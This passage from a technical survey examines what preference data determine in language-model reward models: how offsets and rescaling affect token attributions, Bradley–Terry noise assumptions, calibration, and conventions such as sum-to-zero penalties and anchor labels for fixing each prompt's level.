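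The result depends on where the embedding space has its zero. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and adjusted the network's first-layer biases to compensate. Predictions and gradients stayed the same, but the heatmaps from gradient times input changed.

Subtracting a reference embedding from each token's embedding avoids this problem, because a shift common to all embeddings cancels. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called P2T, which estimates a token's influence as (e_t − e_null) · ∂r/∂e_t, where e_null is the embedding of a padding token. This approximates the change in score from replacing the token with padding, and one backward pass is enough to compute it for every token.

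Analysts often divide each token's absolute attribution by the total to get its share. If the total covers only response tokens, no offset changes the shares, and token a's share is 3/5 under both toy reward functions. If the total includes the prompt token, token a's share is 3/6 under the first function and 3/8 under the second. The offset changes this share through the denominator, even though token a's gradient is the same under both functions.

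P2T computes shares of influence within the response, but the rewards it assigns also depend on the absolute level of the score. If w_t is a token's share of the influence within a reasoning step and R is the step's score, the token's reward is R(1 + ηw_t), where η is 0.5 by default. Adding an offset f to R changes the token's reward by f(1 + ηw_t), so the change is larger for more influential tokens. If the offset makes a positive score negative, the tokens that had the largest rewards get the largest penalties. Wu and colleagues use a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps, and treat the sign of its score as showing whether a step is correct. The sign has no such meaning in a reward model trained only on comparisons.

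*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its attributions from a language model acting as a judge and converts them into shares with a softmax over the response tokens. If this softmax were applied to a reward model, adding an offset to the scores would not change the shares, but rescaling the scores would. In the toy example, the share of *a* would be 0.73, and doubling all scores would raise it to 0.88.

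Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, put response gradients from preference reward models to practical use. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Their method, DATC, gives more weight to tokens where GRPO's update is predicted to raise the reward, judging by the reward model's gradient with the prompt held fixed. They divide this gradient by the spread that GRPO uses to normalise rewards, so the scale cancels as well as the offset. (The cancellation is exact only if the spread comes from the model's scores alone, and their training reward also includes terms for length.)

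Starting from the base version of Qwen3-14B, DATC reached a win rate of 49.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%. The gradients therefore contained useful information about which tokens to reinforce. The experiment does not show that preference data determined those gradients, because they all came from a single trained reward model.

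### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the text. If the score has levelled off there, the gradient can be close to zero for a token that made a large difference. To correct this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input z′ to the actual input z. The attribution of coordinate i is

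(z_i − z′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂z_i (z′ + α(z − z′)) dα,

and the attributions add up to r(z) − r(z′).

One baseline keeps the prompt and replaces the response, for example with padding. The prompt's coordinates don't change, so z_i − z′_i is zero for them and the prompt tokens receive zero attribution. The offset is constant along the path because the prompt is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the response tokens either. The attributions sum to the difference in reward between the response and the baseline response. With a baseline of a = b = 0, the tokens of response 1 receive 2 and 1 under both toy reward functions.

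If the baseline blanks the prompt as well, the response attributions stay the same, because the offset f still has no derivative with respect to the response anywhere on the path. The prompt attributions change by the integrated gradients of f, which add up to f(p) − f(p′), so the total changes by that amount. In the toy example, the prompt token, a and b receive 0.5, 1.5 and 1 under the first function and −3.5, 1.5 and 1 under the second, so the total falls from 3 to −1.

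Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the score. This doesn't help in choosing a baseline for a reward model, because a suitable offset gives any baseline response a score of exactly zero.

The attributions still depend on the baseline. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no such attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used. With a reward model, the baseline response determines which difference in reward the attributions divide up.

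### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. They divide a total among players by crediting each player with the average change it makes when the players are added in random order. Here the players are tokens, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in the set S are present.

Attributions are linear, so adding an offset f to the reward r adds the attributions for f to those for r. A player that never changes the value has an attribution of zero (the null-player property), so the response tokens, which never change f(p), have zero attribution for f. If the prompt tokens are also players, their attributions for f sum to f(p) − f(p′). If the prompt is always present, f(p) cancels from every change in value, and all the attributions stay the same.

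This reasoning requires fixed replacements for absent tokens. A different version averages the score over all inputs in a dataset that share the tokens in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this version can credit an input that the model ignores. In one example, the function is y², but x and y are so closely correlated in the data that x receives half of the total credit of 22.5.

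Responses correlate with prompts in a similar way. The word "dosage" in a response suggests that the prompt was medical, so the word's attribution would include part of any offset that medical prompts have. Offsets would then change the attributions of response tokens, unless the analyst treats the whole prompt as known throughout.

Attributions within a response can also depend on the offset if the empty response is given a fixed value. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of a response, with the prompt fixed. It sets the value of the empty response to zero instead of using the network's score for it. An offset f(x) is then added to the value v(S) of every set of parts S except the empty set, so in each ordering the entire offset is credited to the part added first. Each of N parts comes first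 in 1/N of the orderings and therefore receives f(x)/N.

In the toy example, a and b receive 2 and 1 under the first reward function but 0 and −1 under the second, so b's credit becomes a penalty. The gap between two parts' exact Shapley values is the same under both functions, and Cao and colleagues prove that their redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The convention therefore matters mainly to someone who reads a part's sign as praise or blame. Using the network's own score for the empty response solves the problem, because the values then add up to a reward difference.

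### Rescaling and nonlinear transformations

If the data record only which response people prefer, and not how often they prefer it, they leave open any increasing transformation of the scores, including a change of scale.

Multiplying r by a positive number c multiplies every gradient, integrated gradient and Shapley value by c. Their signs, rankings and shares of a total stay the same.

A nonlinear increasing transformation h does less damage to gradients than to the other methods. By the chain rule,

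∂h(r)/∂e_t = h′(r) · ∂r/∂e_t.

Applying h to the reward multiplies the gradient for every token in a response by the same factor, h′(r), so the tokens' relative gradients stay the same as long as that factor is positive. The factor varies between responses, so gradient sizes cannot be compared across them. The prompt gradient of a reward difference can even change sign, because the gradients of the two rewards are multiplied by different factors. The shares assigned by integrated gradients and Shapley values can change too, because these methods combine scores or gradients from several inputs, which h stretches by different amounts.

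The table applies each change to response 1 in the toy example, using h(r) = r³ + r. The equal entries in the first two columns of numbers reflect general results, except for any equality that depends on the offset being linear in p in this example.

| | Original | Offset of −4p | Doubled | r³ + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of response 1 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 30 |
| Reward difference from response 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
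| Prompt gradient of the score | 1 | −3 | 2 | 28 |
| Prompt gradient of the reward difference | −1 | −1 | −2 | 26 |
| Gradient times input: a, b | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 84, 56 |
| Share of a among response tokens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of a among all tokens | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, same prompt: a, b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 18.7, 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients, prompt also blanked: p, a, b | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | −3.5, 1.5, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 5, 15, 10 |
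| Shapley values, network's score for the empty response: a, b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 16, 14 |
| Shapley values, empty response set to zero: a, b | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 4, 2 | 16, 14 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 2 and 1 for the original scores, but they divide the transformed total of 30 differently. (With the prompt also blanked, the transformation leaves the integrated-gradient shares unchanged only because all three gradients grow in proportion along that particular path.) An analyst who trusts only the order of people's preferences can rely on the relative gradients of tokens within one response, but not on how these two methods divide its score.

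### The assumption the proof needs

The proof differentiates the equation r′(p, e) = r(p, e) + f(p), so the equation has to hold in a neighbourhood of the response's embeddings, not just at the response. For integrated gradients, it has to hold along the whole path from the baseline. For Shapley values that replace absent tokens with real ones, it only has to hold for the token sequences that the network scores.

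The gradient result assumes that any two equivalent reward functions differ only by f(p) at every point of the continuous embedding space, including points that correspond to no token. But people compare text, whose tokens occupy isolated points in that space. Whether their comparisons can establish that the functions differ only by f(p) between those points is a separate question.

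## The view that preferences fix only an order

Preference data determine a reward difference of 1.5 between responses A and B only if the logistic formula correctly describes how people's choices vary. Critics of the standard view argue that the number comes from this assumption and not from the preferences. On their account, comparisons show that people prefer A to B and, if there are enough of them, how consistently they do, but not how much better they think A is.

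### How noise supplies a unit

According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every response has a fixed true score, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick y1 is σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a standard normal distribution, the share is Φ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone model of 1927.

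The choices alone do not give the spread of the biases. Let Δ be the reward difference and k a measure of how consistent annotators are, so that

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(k · Δ).

A probability of 0.818 fixes only the product k · Δ, at 1.5. The difference Δ could be 1.5 with k = 1, or 0.5 with k = 3. The Bradley–Terry model sets k to 1 by convention. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves out an equivalent parameter because rescaling the reward has the same effect, provided that choices are not deterministic.

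Changing k does not affect the ratio between two differences, but the ratio still depends on the shape of the noise. The table shows what we would infer from the same choices in the four-response example under different noise models.

| Assumed noise | A minus B (0.818 prefer A) | C minus D (0.574 prefer C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.50 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Logistic, three times the spread | 4.50 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
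| Normal | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| Logistic, plus 10% of choices entered the wrong way round | 2.16 | 0.38 | 5.7 |

Logistic and normal noise give similar ratios here because their curves have similar shapes in the middle. The ratios diverge when nearly everyone prefers the same response. If people preferred one response to its rival 99.9% of the time, its lead would be 4.6 times A's lead over B under logistic noise, but 3.4 times under normal noise.

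Every row also assumes that annotators are equally consistent on both prompts. If k were five times smaller for prompt 2, C would lead D by exactly as much as A leads B.

Comparisons can in principle test the shape of the noise, because differences in reward must add up. Suppose people prefer A to B, and B to another response H, each with probability 0.818. The probability that they prefer A to H is then 0.953 if the noise is logistic and 0.965 if it is normal. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 1,200 comparisons of A with H to tell these two values apart with reasonable confidence, and preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of a given pair.

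### What Skalse and colleagues prove about noise

Skalse and colleagues study sequences of steps whose rewards add up, and compare what people's choices determine with and without noise. If the noise is logistic with a known k, the choices leave at most a constant in total reward undetermined (Theorems 3.8 and 3.9).

Theorem 3.10 covers people who always choose the fragment with the higher total reward. Such choices never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments they leave only the scale open, because comparing sums of steps provides extra information. For example, a person who prefers one step worth 3 to two steps worth 1 each reveals more than the order of the individual steps. In other environments, the choices leave open any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero. Comparisons of whole responses to a prompt involve no such sums, so noiseless choices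 would determine only the order of the responses.

Under logistic noise, erratic annotators are more informative than perfect ones because their error rate depends on how much better one response is than the other. A perfect annotator always chooses the better response, whether it is slightly better or far better. Skalse and colleagues warn that the stronger theorems rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the difference.

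Losing the size of reward differences can matter for training. Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and colleagues find that order is not enough to compute an optimal policy when actions have random outcomes. Choosing between a guaranteed middling result and a coin flip between a good and a bad one requires knowing how far apart the three results are in value.

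### The missing β in IR³

A reward inferred from a language model's behaviour has the same problem, with the penalty strength β in place of annotators' consistency. Beigi and colleagues' method recovers R*/β plus an offset, where R* is the reward used in training.

The formula for the trained policy implies R* = β log(π_E/π_0) + β log Z(x), but the paper's next equation and loss omit both factors of β. The equations agree only if R changes meaning partway through, from R* to R*/β.

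The corollary that the reward is identifiable up to an offset holds for R*/β. If β is unknown, R* itself is identifiable only up to an offset and a positive scale factor.

To reproduce the original policy from the recovered reward, R*/β, a developer should train with a penalty strength of 1. Beigi and colleagues describe retraining with the original settings, for which the optimal policy is proportional to π_0 · exp(R*/β²). If β were 0.1, the reward's effect on the log-odds between two responses would be ten times too large. Yet GPT-4 rated the retrained and original policies almost equally, which suggests that the rewards were on a different scale in practice or that training stopped well short of the optimum. Their correlations and pairwise accuracies cannot show which explanation is right, because multiplying every score by ten does not change them.

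### How training sets the scale

The noise model relies on the rate at which people choose one response over another. When a pair has only one label, the observed rate is 100% and the corresponding log-odds are infinite. Sun and colleagues contrast typical preference datasets, which have N/2 comparisons for N responses, with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model.

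A network avoids this to some extent by treating similar pairs alike. But if some setting of the linear head orders every training pair correctly, doubling its weights doubles every reward difference and lowers the loss. The loss for a pair is 0.20 at a difference of 1.5, 0.049 at 3, and 0.0025 at 6. It approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite scale minimizes the loss.

Training slows as the scale grows, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − σ(d), where d is the current difference. In the simplest case, where gradient descent acts directly on one difference that starts at zero, moving from 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as long as moving from 0 to 3. The final scale therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and any penalty on large weights. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with a lower probability, which makes the best difference finite,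 but the developer sets that difference by choosing the target. For a pair that the network can fit freely, a target of 0.9 gives a difference of 2.2, and a target of 0.95 gives 2.9.

Real labels often conflict. If the network cannot distinguish similar pairs with opposite labels, no setting of its weights orders every pair as labelled, and the loss has a minimum at a finite reward scale. The scale then reflects how inconsistent people are. If a larger network can memorise the conflicting labels, its reward scale no longer reflects that inconsistency.

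Training can also distort the relative sizes of differences. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights has length

(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The first factor measures how wrong the network is about the pair. The second, the representation distance, measures how differently the network represents the two responses. For the rest of the network, a similar product gives an upper bound on the gradient, assuming that the network is sufficiently smooth.

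One step of gradient descent on the reward model's head changes a pair's reward difference in proportion to the square of the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. If two pairs have the same error but the responses in one are twice as far apart, that pair's reward difference grows four times as fast. The difference therefore grows faster between a refusal and a harmful answer, which look very different, than between a correct program and one with a single bug, which look much alike, even if people prefer the correct program just as consistently.

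When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same reward difference, gradients still increased strongly with representation distance. Among the categories of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. To correct for this, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average, which improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5%. The division removes only one of the two factors of distance from the change in the reward difference, so the rewards of two responses with similar representations still separate more slowly.

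These effects would disappear with unlimited consistent data and training to the optimum, wherever the best-fitting reward differences are finite. In a network trained briefly on one label per comparison, a large reward difference may mean that people agreed on which response was better, that the network represented the two responses differently, or both.

### Whether an order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept that the sizes of reward differences are hard to learn, but argue that developers seldom need them. They aim for order consistency, which means that the learned scores put any two responses in the same order as the true scores. Any increasing transformation of the true reward does this. They show that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will also agree with the true order most of the time. This result assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true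 difference is larger, but not that their errors follow a logistic curve.

This allows a simpler way to train. Sun and colleagues label every response as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier on individual responses, and use its log-odds as the reward. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs across six language models. Existing reward models took the place of human annotators. Each trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500. Classifiers generally picked better responses, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

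Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so this test could not have detected any harm from losing their sizes. KL-regularised training uses the sizes because it weighs the scores against a KL penalty scaled by β. Cubing the scores would therefore change the trained policy but leave every best-of-n choice the same. The order-consistency condition also covers responses to different prompts, which ordinary comparisons do not order.

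Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that order is not enough, because one language model has to answer every prompt and improving some answers makes others worse. In one DPO run, they found that 27% of validation prompts had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen.

They prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm given only which response is better can always choose the best language model. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on which answer to each question is better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about style. The developers' comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

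The theorem does not cover data that reveal choice rates. If larger improvements always produced more consistent choices, by the same rule for every prompt, Bradley–Terry differences could settle the trade-off. But in Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice rates are the same, although the second improvement matters far more.

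The researchers therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took them 6–10% longer than choosing alone. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation and trained language models so that DPO's implicit reward differences matched the scaled amounts. They call this method cardinal DPO.

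In the most direct test, annotators compared two language models that differed on only three prompts, so that they could judge each model as a whole. Cardinal DPO matched their preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO matched the annotators' preference 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%.

Full training gave a more mixed result:

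| Held-out measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on pairs that people valued highly and worse on matters of style, without getting many more pairs right overall. This is the trade-off the method should make, and good evidence that the amounts contain information that ordinary comparisons lack.

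Whitfill and Slocum's evidence that the Bradley–Terry model misrepresents sizes is weaker. On held-out pairs, the squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower for cardinal DPO than for ordinary DPO. But squared error penalises a wrong scale as well as wrong relative sizes, and the training data for ordinary DPO did not include the units. They also point out that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. But that distribution pools many pairs, while the Bradley–Terry assumption concerns variation between judgements of the same pair.

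Stated amounts also require assuming that money measures value in the same way for every prompt, and no money changed hands. Gambles are another way to measure how much better one response is than another without assuming anything about errors. If someone is indifferent between a middling response and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best response and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling response lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for people who maximise expected reward, choices between gambles determine total reward up to a constant and a scale.

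### Choices that no scores can fit

Annotators' consistency may vary between pairs as well as between prompts, because some differences are harder to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

b + k · Δ,

where b is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer shown, and k now measures how much attention the annotator pays to that particular comparison. A nearly even split may mean that two responses are about equally good. It may also mean that one contains a serious error that few people noticed.

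If b is zero and k can take any value for each pair, every set of scores that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the choice rates exactly. This is the clearest case for the view that preferences fix only an order. If b can also vary freely, any scores fit, and the choice rates don't determine even the order.

Xing gives a test for whether one set of scores can reproduce the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The test adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and so on until the sequence returns to A. If such scores exist, each log-odds is the difference between two of them, so the total around any cycle is zero. Conversely, if the total is zero around every cycle, such scores exist.

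In Xing's main example, three responses to one prompt have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators notice the difference between the second and third much more easily than the other two differences. The log-odds are 0.4 for first over second, 0.4 for first over third and 2.0 for second over third, so they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 around the cycle. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores the responses 0.98, 1.11 and 0. This fit ranks the second response above the first because Bradley–Terry is the wrong noise model here, even though the majority choice in each pair matches the true order.

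Xing applied the test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, treating each model as an item with one score. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008). The votes therefore depart from Bradley–Terry, but only slightly. Pooling votes from different people and different prompts can produce cycles by itself, and Xing does not claim that limited attention caused these.

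The test assumes logistic noise, so data can fail it even when every item has a score. In the earlier example with A, B and H, all three responses have scores, but normal noise gives a cycle total of about −0.3. Most preference datasets cannot fail the test, because they have only two responses per prompt, and two responses do not form a cycle.

### The case for calibrated margins

Defenders of reward differences can answer that the logistic formula's predictions are often accurate. A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that people prefer one response, they prefer it about 80% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared score differences with human choices and found that the choice rates followed the logistic curve well. The paper concluded that the scores faithfully encode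 the probabilities of human choices, at least for responses like those in the training data.

Other models' scores need correction before their differences can be read as probabilities. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to chatbot answers instead of on comparisons. They used half of a benchmark's pairs to fit a scale and an offset that turned score differences into probabilities, then tested these probabilities on the other half. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a widely used reward model. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the largest differences raised accuracy to 87%. Larger differences therefore meant more reliable predictions, but estimating the scale required additional labels.

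Calibration also depends on the noise in the training labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset became better calibrated as the researchers added noise to its labels. One would expect this if clean single labels let the reward scale grow too large. The added noise changed the size of the reward differences without changing anyone's preferences.

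Even so, calibrated differences provide more information than an order. A developer can use them to send uncertain cases to a human, or to predict how often people will prefer a new model's answers to an old one's. Why people disagree doesn't matter for these uses, but it does when a developer treats a difference as a measure of importance, since a perfectly calibrated reward model would give nearly the same difference to the corrected spelling mistake and the corrected medical advice.

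## The view that the level of each prompt should be learned from other data

Filtering a dataset requires knowing the level of each prompt's scores, which neither the order of responses within each prompt nor well-calibrated differences can determine. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a language model on the better half of the four responses in the running example. The two highest-scoring responses are A and C under Model 1 but C and D under Model 2, although the two models agree on every comparison that annotators made. Researchers who work on such problems argue that developers should collect data that determine each prompt's level.

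Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, sort the uses of a reward model by whether prompt offsets affect them. Offsets don't affect choices among responses to one prompt. They also don't affect a comparison of two language models by their average score on the same prompts, because they add the same amount to both averages. They do affect a filter that keeps the top fraction of a pool of responses to many prompts, and a cutoff that accepts every response above a certain score.

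Cutoffs also transfer poorly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models. For five of them, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a successor dataset. The successor's responses came from different sources, so part of this increase may reflect a difference in quality.

Offsets can change which response an ensemble of reward models picks, even within one prompt. A cautious developer might score each response with several networks and use the lowest score. Suppose one network gives A 1.2 and B −0.3, and another gives A 0.2 and B 0.5. The minimum is 0.2 for A and −0.3 for B, so the ensemble picks A. Subtracting 2 from both of the second network's scores leaves its predictions about people's choices unchanged, but the minimum becomes −1.8 for A and −1.5 for B, so the ensemble picks B. Averaging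 the two networks' scores avoids this problem, because A leads B by 0.6 in both cases.

### Conventions that fix a level without new information

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they built ensembles, and pointed out that free offsets make the median and the minimum meaningless. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each pair,

η · (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²,

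where η is a small positive number. If a prompt has only one pair, a suitable offset brings the sum to zero without changing the difference, so the penalty costs nothing in fit. Applied to the running example, it turns Model 1 and Model 2 into the same model, with scores of 0.75 for A, −0.75 for B, 0.15 for C and −0.15 for D. If annotators compared three or more responses to a prompt in every combination, the sums could all be zero only if every score were zero. The penalty then also shrinks the differences slightly, which is a reason to keep η small.

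The penalty picks one member of each class of equivalent reward functions, as DPO does by a different rule, but it adds no information about the prompts. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous and both answers to a question about style are excellent, the scores in each pair still average zero. A shared convention is enough for an ensemble, but a developer who uses the scores to filter a dataset assumes that the average response is equally good on every prompt.

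*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar constraint to whole training batches. Its batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation pushes the total reward in each batch towards zero. A single batch can meet this constraint if its offsets cancel. But if the total were zero for every possible batch, swapping one pair for another could not change it. Every pair would then have the same sum, and that sum would have to be zero. The batch constraint therefore favours the same convention as the penalty on pairs, though less directly.

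Hong and colleagues used the constraint for a different purpose, to restrain extreme scores. They found that Bradley–Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary excessively, and they think this is why some reward models fit the training data but generalise poorly. A language model trained with the resulting reward model gave answers 40% shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a win rate 7% higher. These are good reasons to use the constraint, but they do not show whether zero is the right average for each prompt.

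### Ratings of single responses

A rating attaches a number to one response, so it carries information that a comparison lacks. Suppose a network learns to predict ratings by minimising the squared error. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(spread of the errors around their mean) + (mean score − mean rating)².

A prompt offset changes only the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating, not the spread. That gap is smallest when the two means are equal, so the ratings determine the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used no penalty for reward models trained on labels of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual.

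Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on labels of this kind. They sorted users' reactions to about 186,000 chatbot answers into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The network estimates the probabilities that satisfaction exceeds levels 1, 2 and 3. The score is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. This method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally spaced.

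WildReward was designed so that a single cutoff could reject bad answers to any question. The test used 948 held-out answers that users had received well or badly, and measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one. WildReward did considerably better than reward models trained on comparisons. However, the test favours WildReward, because the same automated procedure produced its training labels and the test labels.

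A network can also learn a prompt's level from ratings only if the ratings contain one. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are public datasets in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variance in ratings in HelpSteer's validation data, but almost none in HelpSteer2. The datasets differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedure, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not tell which of these explains the gap. If the rating procedure does, part of what a network learns as a prompt's level comes from how the developer collected the ratings.

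### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. In the running example, Model 1 predicts that people prefer A to C with probability 0.69, and Model 2 predicts 0.10, so a few dozen of these comparisons would be enough to tell the models apart. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't distinguish them, however many are collected.

Each comparison of this kind fixes the difference between two prompts' offsets. If enough of them link the prompts, only one constant shared by every prompt remains undetermined, as in the more general setting that Skalse and colleagues studied. A chain linking 1,000 prompts needs 999 well-measured differences. The shared constant does not affect filters that keep a top fraction, but it matters to anyone who treats zero as the border between good and bad.

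Another reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts is that annotators make fewer mistakes on them. Two responses by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes it hard to pick the better one. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their Gaussian example, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly when the variance of scores within a prompt and the annotators' sensitivity are both 1. If the prompts' average scores have a variance of 3, a cross-prompt pair is equivalent to a same-prompt pair with variance 4, and annotators label 77.8% of such pairs correctly. They prove that accuracy improves, on average, for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of scores, provided that annotators' accuracy rises with the difference in score at a diminishing rate.

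They tested this with 40,000 simulated annotations for each of six language models and two datasets. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses in best-of-n sampling than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and largely disappeared when the two were the best and worst of ten.

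The experiment leaves two doubts about levels. The first is that best-of-n sampling cannot show whether they improved. The second is that the simulated annotator is a reward model, so it can compare any two texts by subtracting their scores, but a person asked whether a poem is better than a tax calculation may have no settled answer, or may answer according to which task seems more important.

### Anchor labels

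Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that also represent disagreement. Their network returns two numbers for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s, and they assume that the value people place on the response follows a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

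Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)).

Adding a constant to every mean leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. Preferences therefore determine less in this model than in the Bradley–Terry model, whose noise has a fixed spread.

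The remedy is to add anchor labels, which record whether a response's value reaches a fixed threshold. With thresholds τ1 < τ2, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good", the probability of reaching threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k) / s).

Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both r and s for every response that the data cover. Write z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), the point at which the cumulative normal distribution equals q_k. The two probabilities give two equations, r − τ1 = s · z1 and r − τ2 = s · z2. Subtracting one from the other gives

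s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2), and then r = τ1 + s · z1.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and that 84.1% of people find a response acceptable and 30.9% find it good. Then z1 is 1 and z2 is −0.5, so both s and r are 0.67. One threshold would give only the ratio (r − τ1)/s, which would be enough to fix the level if s were already known.

The proof does not use comparisons. Two anchor probabilities are enough to place each response on the scale, and comparisons make the estimates more precise. The theorem also requires each threshold to mean the same thing on every prompt. The numbers 0 and 1 are a convention, so the labels determine only where a response stands relative to "acceptable" and "good".

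Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues made their own. They scored each response with another reward model, or with ratings from people or a language model, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. A network trained this way gets its levels from the outside scorer. If that scorer was trained only on comparisons, its preference data did not determine those levels either. In a simulation with known values, the method recovered both means and variances. It also improved PPO training and best-of-n selection on real data, though such gains are weak evidence about levels.

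### Teaching a network the level of each prompt

*Poolwise* contains the most direct test of whether learned levels help. In its filtering task, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% that a reward model scores highest, and judge the model by the average human rating of the responses kept. They separately report the model's accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

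For the main experiment they trained networks on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They used the squared-error loss with its two parts separated, and changed only the part that concerns the mean:

- The correct-mean model learned to match each prompt's mean score to its mean rating.
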